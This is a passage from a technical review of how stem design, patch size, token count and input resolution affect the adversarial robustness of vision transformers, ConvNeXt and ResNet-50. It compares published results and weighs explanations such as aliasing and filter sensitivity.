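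Even with the extra epochs, the networks with convolutional stems were 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate than the patchify ones before adversarial training. More direct evidence comes from runs in which Singh and colleagues, while designing the stems, skipped the extra epochs and began adversarial training with a randomly initialized stem. All the networks in the table had 50 epochs of adversarial training with heavy augmentation.

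| Network and stem | Extra ordinary training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, patchify | none | 39.2% | 37.3% | 16.2% |
| ViT-S, four convolutions | none | 43.3% | 46.3% | 27.0% |
| ViT-S, four convolutions | 100 epochs | 44.0% | 47.1% | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patchify | none | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, two convolutions | none | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, two convolutions | 100 epochs | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |

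For ViT-S, 4.1 of the 4.8 points gained on ℓ∞ remain without the extra training, so the stem accounts for most of the gain. ConvNeXt-T's small gain on ℓ∞ disappears, which suggests it came from the extra training, but its large gains on ℓ2 and ℓ1 remain.

The extra training also adds compute. By Singh and colleagues' count, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem and one attack step needs 100 passes through the network per image and reaches 46.4%. With patches and two attack steps, it needs 150 passes and reaches 46.5%. The convolutional version saves a third of the passes only for someone who already has suitable weights, because the 100 epochs of ordinary training needed to produce them require another 100 passes per image.

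The opposite change can be tested on InternImage, a recent network with a convolutional stem. It is built from deformable convolutions, whose filters adjust their sampling positions to the image. Singh and colleagues replaced its stem with ConvNeXt's 4×4 patches and trained this version on unmodified photographs for 50 epochs, so this time the patchify version had the extra training. They then trained both versions adversarially for 50 epochs.

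InternImage scored 47.0% on ℓ∞ with either stem. Switching from convolutions to patches lowered its accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2% on ℓ2 and from 25.9% to 24.5% on ℓ1. Singh and colleagues take this as further support for convolutional stems. The direction agrees with their other results, but the differences are only slightly larger than chance could produce, and far smaller than the 10 points seen in ConvNeXt-T. The test is better evidence that, at least with this backbone, a patch stem can come close to a convolutional one on the unseen norms.

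### Filter size and the pace of shrinking

A convolutional stem differs from a patchify stem in several ways. Singh and colleagues varied some of these differences separately in ConvNeXt-T, each time initializing the stem randomly and the rest of the network with pre-trained weights.

| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
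| 7×7, stride 4 | 69.8% | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Overlap alone, in the second row, barely changed robustness to ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Shrinking the image in two steps may have added a point on ℓ∞. Robustness to the unseen norms improved greatly only when the first filter became smaller. Going from 7×7 to 3×3 added 9.0 points on both ℓ2 and ℓ1 but lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 1.4 points. With ordinary pre-training, the last two stems performed almost identically, and Singh and colleagues chose the 3×3 version because it needs less computation.

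The five convolutional stems tested in ViT-S differed in their number of channels and how quickly they shrank the grid. All scored between 45.3% and 46.4% on ℓ2, about 8 or 9 points above the patchify stem. Scores on the other norms depended more on the design. The standard stem, which halves the grid four times, did best on ℓ∞ with 43.3%. Keeping 48 channels until the last layer reduced this to 41.1%. A stem that does all its shrinking in the first two of four layers scored only 39.3% on ℓ∞, no better than the patchify stem. However, it reached 33.2% on ℓ1, compared with 27.0% for the standard stem.

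Extra computation doesn't explain these differences. The stem with fewer channels adds 0.10 billion operations to ViT-S and gains 1.9 points on ℓ∞, while the fast-shrinking stem adds 0.20 billion and gains only 0.1 points.

### Stride, overlap and max-pooling in ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues compared stems in ResNet-50, using single-step training and evaluating on the full validation set. One of their alternatives, postponed downsampling, comes from RegNet, an earlier convolutional network. Postponed downsampling keeps the 7×7 convolution but drops max-pooling, and the first block after the stem halves the grid instead.

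| Stem of ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7, stride 2, max-pooling (original) | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| 4×4, stride 3 | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| 4×4, stride 2 | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| 4×4, stride 1 | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| 2×2, stride 2 (smaller patches) | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| 7×7, stride 2, postponed downsampling | 57.1% | 33.1% |

Robust accuracy rises steadily as the stride of the 4×4 filter falls from 4 to 1 and neighbouring regions overlap more. At stride 1, it matches the accuracy of postponed downsampling. Peng and colleagues credit both the smaller stride and the overlap. The 2×2 patches help separate the two effects because they have a stride of 2 but no overlap. They gain only 0.2 points over 4×4 patches, which could be chance. Enlarging the filter to 4×4 at stride 2 makes the regions overlap and adds another 0.9 points. Overlap,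 or the larger region that comes with it, therefore seems to matter more here than stride.

A smaller stride also enlarges the stem's output grid, so some of the gain in the sweep may come from processing the image at higher resolution. ConvNeXt-T did not benefit from overlap on ℓ∞, so the sweep's result may not carry over to other backbones.

Even the patchify stem beat ResNet's original stem by 1.1 points in robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Convolutional stems therefore include both the worst stem in the table and one that is nearly the best.

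In *RobArch*, an earlier study of ResNet-50, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed max-pooling from the stem without adding any other downsampling. This raised robust accuracy from 30.4% to 32.9%, compared with 33.1% when they moved the downsampling into the first block, so removing max-pooling from the stem seems to account for nearly all of the gain. Moving the downsampling is still the better choice, because clean accuracy is a point higher and every later layer has to process only about a quarter as many positions.

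Croce and Hein also replaced ResNet-50's own stem with 4×4 patches and measured ℓ2 robustness, which Peng and colleagues did not measure. They trained each network for 16 epochs with one attack step and tested it on 1,000 images with the APGD attacks from AutoAttack. With ReLU, the patches raised accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 16.7% to 35.4% and changed accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 28.1% to 27.4%, a difference well within sampling error. With GELU, they raised ℓ2 accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 29.6% to 33.4%. In most of the other networks, however, 3×3 convolutions beat patches.

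### Stem width and training collapse

Widening the output of ResNet-50's stem is one of the least compute-intensive changes available. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, going from 64 to 96 channels raised PGD-10 accuracy from 30.6% to 32.1% and clean accuracy by 1.2 points, while adding about 10,000 parameters and roughly 2% more computation. Reducing the stem to 32 channels lowered robust accuracy to 29.7%, though at a perturbation budget of 8/255 the narrow stem did slightly better than the original.

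Postponing downsampling gained 2.5 points and widening the stem gained 1.5 when each was tested separately. When Peng and colleagues applied both to a ResNet-50 whose depth and width they had already adjusted, the two together gained only 1.0 point, and clean accuracy barely changed.

The size of the stem's filter can also determine whether single-step training works. In the earlier study, Peng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's 7×7 filter with a 5×5 or 3×3 one, and PGD-10 accuracy fell below 1% because of catastrophic overfitting. The original network avoids this in the same set-up, and a version with a 9×9 filter trained normally and reached 31.2%.

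They recommend the 7×7 filter, but a failed run shows only that small filters are risky with this training method, not how robust a network with small filters would be after successful training. Singh and colleagues trained 3×3 stems in ConvNeXt-T without such a collapse, even with one attack step. Patches can bring the same risk. Croce and Hein found that ConvNeXt-T and a ResNet-50 with patches and depthwise convolutions both collapsed in their 100-epoch runs when the single attack step started from the unmodified image. They prevented this by using up to two steps for ConvNeXt-T and up to three for the ResNet-50.

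### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The adversarial results above come from two research groups: Singh, Croce and Hein in Tübingen, and Peng and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel. Little recent work tests the stem separately from the rest of the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares whole pre-trained networks, which differ in much more than their first layers.

The closest recent test, in *E-ConvNeXt* (2025), used ordinary training. In a lightweight version of ConvNeXt, a ResNet-style convolutional stem raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and added 0.5 billion operations. A hybrid of the convolutional and patchify stems gained another 0.1 points without adding more operations. This suggests a small benefit on unmodified images but doesn't show whether either stem helps against attacks.

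Very large networks can also do well with patches. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L with their usual patchify stems, and both were among the 24 highest-ranked robust ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues took from RobustBench in February 2025. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the stem, because the networks also differ in size and training.

### Which stem for which backbone

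For a ViT, the four-layer convolutional stem is the best default. It gained at least 1.6 points against ℓ∞ attacks at every size tested, and much more in ViT-S. The main exception is when ℓ1 attacks matter most in a larger ViT, where patches did slightly better. For ViT-S, the stems that shrink the image early are worth trying if ℓ1 attacks matter more than ℓ∞ attacks.

For ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S, the two-layer 3×3 stem is worth using if the network may face attacks other than ℓ∞. A designer concerned only with ℓ∞ can keep the patch stem and its public weights. Keeping the patch stem makes even more sense for ConvNeXt-B, where the three-layer stem gained less than two points on any norm.

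For a ResNet, postponed downsampling and 96 stem channels add little compute and improve both clean and robust accuracy. The 7×7 filter should stay if training uses a single attack step. If robustness to ℓ2 attacks is important, 4×4 patches with GELU are better supported by direct evidence, because published tests of postponed downsampling alone cover only ℓ∞ attacks.

A designer who adds a convolutional stem to a pre-trained ViT-S can copy the remaining weights and start adversarial training immediately. Singh and colleagues first ran 100 epochs of ordinary training, but this raised ℓ∞ robustness by only 0.7 points. It raised ConvNeXt-T's by 1.3 points, but skipping it did not reduce robustness on the unseen norms, and improving that robustness is the main reason to change ConvNeXt-T's stem.

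## Why the first layers matter more than in standard training

In ordinary training, a convolutional stem mainly makes a vision transformer easier to train. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, replaced the patchify stem of several vision transformers with a stack of 3×3 convolutions and removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal. Switching from the AdamW optimiser to plain gradient descent lowered the accuracy of the patchify models by up to 10 points, and their long runs often failed to converge. The drop in accuracy was much smaller with the convolutional stem.

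The convolutional versions also trained well across a wider range of settings. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of ViT-B's size by gradient descent with 64 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay. About 60% of the runs with convolutions came within 4 points of the best result, compared with less than 20% of the runs with patches.

The accuracy gain was modest and shrank as training went on. For a network about the size of ViT-S, it was 3.7 percentage points after 50 epochs, 2.4 after 100, 1.6 after 200 and 1.0 after 400.

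The gain from changing the stem lasts longer in adversarial training than in standard training. In experiments by Singh and colleagues with heavy augmentation and a pre-trained starting point, ViT-S gained 4.8 points of ℓ∞ robust accuracy after 50 epochs and still 4.1 after 300. ConvNeXt-T gained about 10 points of ℓ2 robust accuracy, an effect not seen in standard training. But the stem doesn't always matter more in adversarial training. When ViT-S was adversarially trained for 50 epochs from random initial weights, it gained only 2.6 points, less than the 3.7 points of clean accuracy that a similar network gained in standard training.

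Four explanations seem plausible: easier optimisation, a less sensitive first layer, less aliasing, and no borders between patches. They lead to different predictions about the effects of stride and overlap, and about robustness to attack norms not used in training.

### Easier optimisation

Because adversarial training is harder to optimise than standard training and some runs fail completely, a stem that steadies training should help more there. If this is the whole explanation, coarse patches should do the most harm, and the stem's benefit should shrink when training starts from a good network or runs for longer. The stem should also give no special benefit on the unseen norms, since better optimisation lowers only the ℓ∞ loss used in training.

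As predicted, coarse patches hurt accuracy more than small ones. Xiao and colleagues built stems with three 3×3 convolutions followed by a patch layer of varying size. After 50 epochs of ordinary training, the error was 24.3% with 2×2 or 4×4 patches, 25.1% with 8×8 and 26.2% with 16×16. The fully convolutional stem had an error of 24.0%, and the plain patchify stem had 27.7%. Patches of 2×2 or 4×4 therefore added only 0.3 percentage points to the error of the fully convolutional stem. This fits the ℓ∞ adversarial results, where ViT-S, which has 16×16 patches, gained much more from convolutions than ConvNeXt-T, which has 4×4 patches.

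The other predictions of the easier-optimisation explanation fail. Starting from an ordinarily trained network should have reduced ViT-S's gain, but it doubled the gain. Six times as much training should also have reduced the gain, but it barely did. Easier optimisation also doesn't explain why ConvNeXt-T gained ten times as much on ℓ2 as on ℓ∞.

A sweep of training settings with both patch and convolutional stems would test this explanation directly. Singh and colleagues varied weight decay, but only in networks with convolutional stems. Raising it tenfold lowered robust accuracy from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S and from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T, so adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings even with a convolutional stem. It is unknown whether a patch stem would have made it more sensitive.

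### The sensitivity of a single filter

A filter in the first layer multiplies each colour value it covers by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the largest possible shift in the filter's output is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i \;=\; \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign.

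To compare filters of different sizes, suppose the n weights have equal magnitude and their squares sum to 1. Each weight then has magnitude 1/√n, their absolute values sum to √n, and the largest shift is ε√n.

| First filter | Inputs (n) | Largest shift | Shift at ε = 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3×3 | 27 | 5.2ε | 0.08 |
| 4×4×3 | 48 | 6.9ε | 0.11 |
| 5×5×3 | 75 | 8.7ε | 0.14 |
| 7×7×3 | 147 | 12.1ε | 0.19 |
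| 16×16×3 | 768 | 27.7ε | 0.43 |

A ViT's patch filter is thus about five times as sensitive as a 3×3 filter, while ConvNeXt's is only a third more sensitive. This difference could explain why the ℓ∞ gain is large in ViT-S and small in ConvNeXt-T, but so could easier optimisation.

The same reasoning fails on the unseen norms, ℓ2 and ℓ1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an ℓp perturbation of size ε can change a linear function by up to ε times the ℓq norm of its weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a filter with n weights of equal size and an ℓ2 norm of 1, the largest change is ε√n under ℓ∞, ε under ℓ2 and ε/√n under ℓ1. Smaller filters should therefore help against ℓ∞ attacks, make no difference against ℓ2 and hurt against ℓ1. In ConvNeXt-T, shrinking the first filter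 from 7×7 to 3×3 instead lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and raised it against the other two.

Stride and overlap don't appear in the formula at all. Yet a smaller stride alone made the ResNet-50 of Peng and colleagues more robust.

Even where the calculation fits the data, it proves little, because later layers multiply the shift again. If the two layers of ConvNeXt's convolutional stem have 48 channels between them, each filter in the second layer combines 3 × 3 × 48 = 432 values. Under the same assumptions, it can multiply a shift by √432 = 20.8. The limit for both layers together is then 5.2ε × 20.8 = 108ε, which reverses the ranking because the patchify stem's limit is only 6.9ε. For the four convolutions in ViT-S, the limit is about 132,000ε. These limits ignore normalisation and activation functions. They are also far too high, because the same pixels feed many filters and an attacker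 cannot push every filter's output in the worst direction at once.

Treating the whole stem as one filter makes the comparison fairer. Each output of ViT-S's convolutional stem depends on 31 × 31 × 3 = 2,883 colour values. If the weights were spread evenly, the output could shift by up to 53.7ε, about twice the patchify stem's 27.7ε. Stacked convolutions give more weight to the centre of their region, which lowers the figure, but not necessarily below 27.7ε.

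The effect of an attack also depends on how strongly a filter responds to the photograph itself. On an area of uniform brightness v, a filter with equal positive weights responds with v√n, and the attack shifts that response by ε√n, so the ratio of shift to response is ε/v for every filter size. Enlarging a filter makes it more vulnerable only if it responds weakly to the photograph, as filters that pick out fine detail do.

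A more general reason for doubt is a proof by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that, in common ReLU networks with standard random weights, vulnerability to small perturbations grows with the square root of the number of input values and hardly depends on the architecture. A stem's advantage would then have to arise during training, from the weights that the stem makes easier to find.

### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when a layer keeps too few positions to represent a fine pattern, so the pattern reappears as a coarse one. Suppose an attacker alternately raises and lowers the pixels in a row by 4/255, creating nearly invisible stripes. If the next layer keeps every second pixel, it may keep only the raised ones, which turns the stripes into a uniform brightening. Averaging neighbouring pixels first would remove the stripes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial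 Attacks*, constructed an attack like this against a simple strided edge detector.

Aliasing, unlike the other explanations, directly explains why the first layers should matter more under attack. Photographs contain little very fine detail, so downsampling them without blurring first seldom hurts ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can add as much fine detail as the perturbation budget allows. If aliasing is the cause, a large stride should hurt robustness and overlap between filter windows should help, because a filter wider than its stride can blur the image before sampling it.

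Experiments on downsampling support the general idea. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) replaced a network's downsampling steps with an operation that converts the feature map into frequencies, discards those too high for the smaller grid, and converts the rest back. In ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a weak PGD attack at 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%. In training with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, it prevented catastrophic overfitting and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 36.7%. Conventional blurring before downsampling did not prevent the overfitting.

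Preventing a collapse only helps where training would otherwise collapse, though, and single-step training on ImageNet usually doesn't collapse at 4/255. There, a ResNet-50 with the new pooling scored 27.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.2% for the published network of Wong and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher, so pooling was probably not the only difference. On CIFAR-100, where the baseline did not collapse either, the pooling gained 4.3 points on ℓ∞ but only 0.6 on ℓ2. The stem of ConvNeXt-T helps more on ℓ2 than on ℓ∞.

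Grabinski and Keuper (2023) found in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* that the method's sharp frequency cut still causes artefacts through spectral leakage, in which energy from one frequency spreads into others. Their revised version made networks more robust without adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba come closest to reproducing the effect on unseen norms. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially against ℓ∞ perturbations on TinyImageNet, whose images are 64×64 pixels, with and without anti-aliasing in the first two of five blocks. Anti-aliasing lowered robust accuracy from 35.7% to 33.4% under 20-step PGD at 4/255, but raised it from 40.4% to 51.7% under the middle of three ℓ2 budgets. In ordinary training, anti-aliasing only the first two or three blocks gave nearly the full benefit in all but one of their tests, which also suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the early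 layers.

These ℓ2 results should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on them. Under a single-step ℓ2 attack, accuracy fell only from 57.0% on clean images to 54.4% at the largest budget, and 20-step PGD lowered it to 47.1%. Such a small drop under the single-step attack can be a sign of gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba dismiss this concern because their modifications are differentiable, but a differentiable network can still have gradients that mislead an attack. They also changed the activation function to let at least 60% of each channel's values through, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of downsampling.

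The aliasing explanation is consistent with only some of the ImageNet stem results. It fits the benefit of a smaller stride in ResNet-50 and the finding that 2×2 patches, which cannot blur across their edges, helped much less than overlapping 4×4 filters. But in ConvNeXt-T, a 7×7 filter with a stride of 4 barely improved ℓ2 robustness over 4×4 patches, even though it is large enough to blur well. Smaller filters, which are worse at blurring, did much better.

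Croce and Hein doubled ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy by replacing the overlapping 7×7 filter and max-pooling with patches. Aliasing could explain this gain only if max-pooling was the main source of aliasing, which is possible because taking a maximum creates new fine detail.

A patchify stem can also keep fine and coarse patterns separate. ConvNeXt-T's stem maps the 48 numbers in each patch to 96 channels, which leaves enough room for both.

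### Borders between patches

In a patchify stem, neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border go into different tokens. Each pixel also always lines up with the same position in the filter, whereas with overlapping filters it lines up with several. *LeViT* (2021), a paper on a fast vision transformer, notes that heavy overlap makes filters smooth because nearby pixels receive approximately the same gradient, and that ViT's patches do not overlap.

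The borders leave visible traces in adversarial perturbations. Croce and Hein plotted ℓ2 perturbations for three networks with standard training. The perturbations for DeiT-S had a clear grid that resembled its token grid. The grid was fainter for XCiT-S, which contains convolutions as well as attention, and absent for ResNet-50.

If the borders caused the weakness, overlap should remove it regardless of filter size, and the weakness should be greatest when an attack lines up with the grid. Croce and Hein tested alignment with a different kind of attack, which replaces a 16×16-pixel square of the image with freely chosen content. In DeiT-S with standard training, squares that exactly covered one token raised the loss much more than squares that straddled four. This difference disappeared after adversarial training, when DeiT-S classified 24.7% of images correctly with aligned squares and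 22.5% with straddling ones. Adversarial training thus seems to remove much of the grid's influence, at least for this attack, and the plots of grid-shaped perturbations show only networks trained without it.

The stem comparisons also give little support to the idea that borders between patches hurt robustness. Overlap alone helped ConvNeXt-T only slightly, mainly against ℓ1 attacks, and ResNet-50's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose when patches introduced borders.

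### The gains on unseen norms

Singh and colleagues called the large ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains an open question, and none of the four explanations resolves it. Croce and Hein had earlier conjectured that patches help ResNet-50 because a patchify stem works on small, separate groups of inputs, which acts as a kind of dimensionality reduction. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 norm of a vector lies between its ℓ∞ norm and √d times that norm, so the two norms can differ less when d is small. Training against one should then protect better against the other.

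For a single filter, the conjecture is that training against ℓ∞ perturbations limits the sum S of the absolute weights but leaves the ℓ2 sensitivity of a large filter much less constrained. Sensitivity to ℓ2 perturbations depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a given S, this root can lie anywhere between S/√n and S, where n is the number of weights. On RGB input, that range spans a factor of 5.2 for a 3×3 filter and 27.7 for a 16×16 patch.

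This explanation makes filter size the deciding factor, and several results fit it. ℓ2 accuracy rose when ResNet-50 went from 7×7 filters to 4×4 patches, when ViT-S went from 16×16 patches to 3×3 filters, and when ConvNeXt-T's first filter shrank from 7×7 to 5×5 and then to 3×3. But ConvNeXt-T's 4×4 patches did no better than its 7×7 filters. In ViT-S, a stem that began with a 7×7 filter at stride 4 matched the 3×3 stem on ℓ2 (46.4% against 46.3%) and beat it on ℓ1 (32.6% against 27.0%).

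The starting weights can matter as much as the stem. When Singh and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained network instead of random weights, ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem gained 13.5 points on ℓ2, more than it gained from the convolutional stem under any training recipe. Both runs used the same stem geometry, so the weights that training finds must matter too. Singh and colleagues released their trained networks, so anyone could compare the absolute and squared weights of the first filters across stems without more training.

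## Setting patch size, token count and input resolution

The stem also determines how many positions the rest of the network processes. In a ViT this number is the token count, and a designer can raise it by using smaller patches or a larger input image. Either change adds a lot of computation but hardly any parameters.

### Tokens and their cost

An image with sides of H pixels, cut into squares with sides of p pixels, gives

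$$N=\left(\frac{H}{p}\right)^2$$

tokens. A ViT usually adds one more, the class token, which feeds the final classifier. Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with N². Halving the patch size quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the number of comparisons by 16.

The other layers of a transformer block process each token separately, and their cost grows only with N. For tokens with D channels, one block needs about

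$$12ND^2+2N^2D$$

multiplications, where the second term is the attention between tokens. ViT-S has 12 blocks and 384 channels. With 16-pixel patches the formula gives 4.6 billion operations per image, which matches the 4.61 billion that Singh and colleagues report. The table extends the estimate to smaller patches on a 224-pixel image.

| Patch size | Tokens | Pairs of tokens | Operations per image | Share from attention between tokens |
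| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 196 | 38,416 | 4.6 billion | 8% |
| 8 | 784 | 614,656 | 22 billion | 25% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 9,834,496 | 157 billion | 58% |

The quadratic term is small when there are few tokens, so reducing the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels multiplies computation by about 5, not 16. Reducing it from 8 to 4 multiplies computation by another 7. The linear and quadratic terms are equal when N = 6D, which is 2,304 tokens for ViT-S.

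The parameter count barely reflects any of this. With 8-pixel patches, the linear layer that makes the tokens shrinks from 294,912 weights to 73,728, while the position embeddings, learned vectors that mark where each token sits in the image, grow from 75,264 numbers to 301,056. These changes nearly cancel, so the total changes by fewer than 5,000 parameters out of 22 million.

Memory can become the limit before training time does. ViT-S has six attention heads per block, and each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. With 4-pixel patches, the model computes about 700 million attention weights per image, which take up 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each if the program stores them for the backward pass. Adversarial training needs this memory at every attack step as well as at the weight update.

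Some designs avoid the quadratic term. ConvNeXt-T starts with 3,136 positions but needs only 4.5 billion operations, because it mixes positions with small filters and shrinks the grid from stage to stage. XCiT keeps a constant number of tokens but computes attention between channels instead of between tokens, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N. Small convolutions in each of its blocks pass information between neighbouring tokens.

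This form of attention takes less compute and doesn't seem to reduce robustness. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S with the same recipe on ImageNet. XCiT-S12, with 4.8 billion operations, reached 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and DeiT-S, with 4.6 billion, reached 37.9%. Both networks had 196 tokens. XCiT's convolutional stem and the convolutions in its blocks may account for the difference.

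### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Reducing the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels at an input resolution of 224×224 gives the network smaller patches of the same image. The attacker's options stay the same, since the image still has 150,528 colour values.

Keeping 16-pixel patches and doubling the image's side length to 448 pixels also gives 784 tokens. Each token covers the same part of the scene as an 8-pixel patch does at 224 pixels, and the computation is almost identical. But the larger image has 602,112 colour values, so it can show finer detail and the attacker has four times as many values to change. None of the experiments below trains both networks with the same recipe, which would separate the effect of token count from the effect of image size.

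A designer can also train at 224 pixels and enlarge the images only at test time. The weights stay the same, and training takes no extra compute. A convolutional network accepts the larger images without modification. A ViT needs new position embeddings, usually made by interpolating the old ones, for example from a 14×14 grid to an 18×18 grid for 288-pixel images.

### The evidence on patch size

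Smaller patches make ViTs more accurate in ordinary training, and Debenedetti and colleagues cite this as the reason XCiT uses attention that needs less compute. The effect of smaller patches is mostly untested in adversarial training.

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test on ImageNet, comparing 4×4 and 2×2 patches in ResNet-50. The smaller patches gave the stem's output four times as many positions and needed more computation, but robust accuracy hardly changed. This is some evidence against using very small patches in a convolutional network, but only weak evidence about reducing a ViT's patch size from 16 pixels to 8.

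Croce and Hein gave ResNet-50 a patchify stem and found a large gain in ℓ2 robustness. The old and new stems both output a 56×56 grid, so computation was nearly equal. They tested only one patch size, so the gain is not a reason to use smaller patches.

Debenedetti and colleagues had to reduce the patch size to fine-tune their ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, whose 32-pixel images would give only four tokens with 16-pixel patches. XCiT's stem has four convolutions with a stride of 2. They set the first two strides to 1, which reduced the patch size to 4 pixels and gave 64 tokens. The best learning rate was four times the one used on ImageNet, probably because the altered stem needed more retraining. After 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, XCiT-S12 reached 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They don't report results with 16-pixel patches, so the gain from using smaller patches is unknown.

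Singh and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt-T to CIFAR-10 in a similar way, by reducing strides in the stem and the first downsampling step. Its robust accuracy was 56.0%, practically the same as XCiT-S12's, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 92.7% against 90.1%. The adapted ConvNeXt-T needs roughly three times as much computation per image, because its early stages work on a 32×32 grid while XCiT-S12 has 64 tokens throughout. It was not measurably more robust despite the finer grid, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of grid size.

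*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the smallest patches. It trained ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 on CIFAR, where the number after the slash is the patch size, and compared them with WideResNet-70-16, a very wide 70-layer ResNet that had long led the CIFAR rankings. All the networks trained on real images mixed with 50 million images from a generative model.

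After 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the WideResNet reached 70.7%. ViT-B/2 used 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the WideResNet. The ViT-B/2 figure seems to leave out the attention between tokens, which adds about 1.2 billion by the formula above, but even with attention included, ViT-B/2 needs about 40% less computation. On CIFAR-100, the two networks were practically tied at 42.7%.

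The paper's headline result compares models whose computation is less evenly matched. ViT-L/2 reached 75.0%, but it needs about 81 billion operations per image by the same formula, and it trained for 10,000 epochs. Its training took roughly ten times as much computation as the WideResNet's. At 2,000 epochs, it scored 72.2%.

Wu and colleagues also tuned the training settings for their transformers and used a different optimiser, Lion. Switching a smaller WideResNet to Lion changed its robust accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.4%, so Lion alone doesn't explain the result. But every transformer had 2-pixel patches, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of patch size. Relative to image size, these patches are only slightly finer than usual. A 2-pixel patch spans a sixteenth of a CIFAR image's side, as a 14-pixel patch would at 224 pixels, and the resulting 256 tokens are not many more than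 the usual 196.

Theory doesn't settle the direction either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Of the M input tokens, one carries the class signal and the rest carry noise, and the attacker can change every token by up to τ in ℓ2 norm. When τ is small compared with the signal, attention learns to favour the signal token. At moderate τ, the attention weights stay close to 1/M, so the network roughly averages its tokens. It then behaves like a linear model and needs about M times as many training iterations.

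The proof assumes that the number of tokens stays bounded, and smaller patches also change τ, so this doesn't necessarily mean that many tokens are a handicap under strong attacks. At 4/255, an attack can change a 16-pixel patch by at most 0.43 in ℓ2 norm, and an 8-pixel patch by at most 0.22. If the signal is spread evenly over the patch, it also halves, so the ratio that matters in the theory stays the same.

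Without a direct test, smaller patches can be judged by comparing their computation with that of a larger model. ViT-S with 8-pixel patches would need 22 billion operations, more than the 17.6 billion of ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. In the 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues, ViT-B was more robust than ViT-S by 10.8 points when both used patchify stems and by 8.6 points when both used convolutional stems. Smaller patches would have to improve ViT-S by about that much to be the better use of computation, unless the number of parameters is the limiting factor.

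### Why a larger image gives the attacker more room

An ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so a larger image allows a longer perturbation overall. An image with sides of H pixels has 3H² colour values. If the attacker changes each one by the full ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt{3H^2}=\sqrt{3}\,\epsilon H$$

At 4/255 this is 6.1 for 224 pixels, 7.0 for 256, 7.8 for 288 and 10.3 for 380.

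Increasing the image size also does not limit the attacker. An attacker who has found a successful perturbation at 224 pixels can enlarge it along with the photograph. The result still fits the budget, because repeating or averaging neighbouring values never creates a change larger than the largest one already present. The larger image allows finer patterns too.

A longer perturbation is not necessarily more harmful, because enlarging the photograph from 224 to 288 pixels also increases the photograph's own ℓ2 norm by the same proportion, about 29%. The effect depends on how the network combines the input values. If it sums all n of them with weights of magnitude 1/√n, the perturbation can shift the result by at most ε√n, as for a single filter, and this limit rises from 6.1 at 224 pixels to 7.8 at 288. If the network averages the values instead, each weight is 1/n and the largest shift is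 ε at any resolution.

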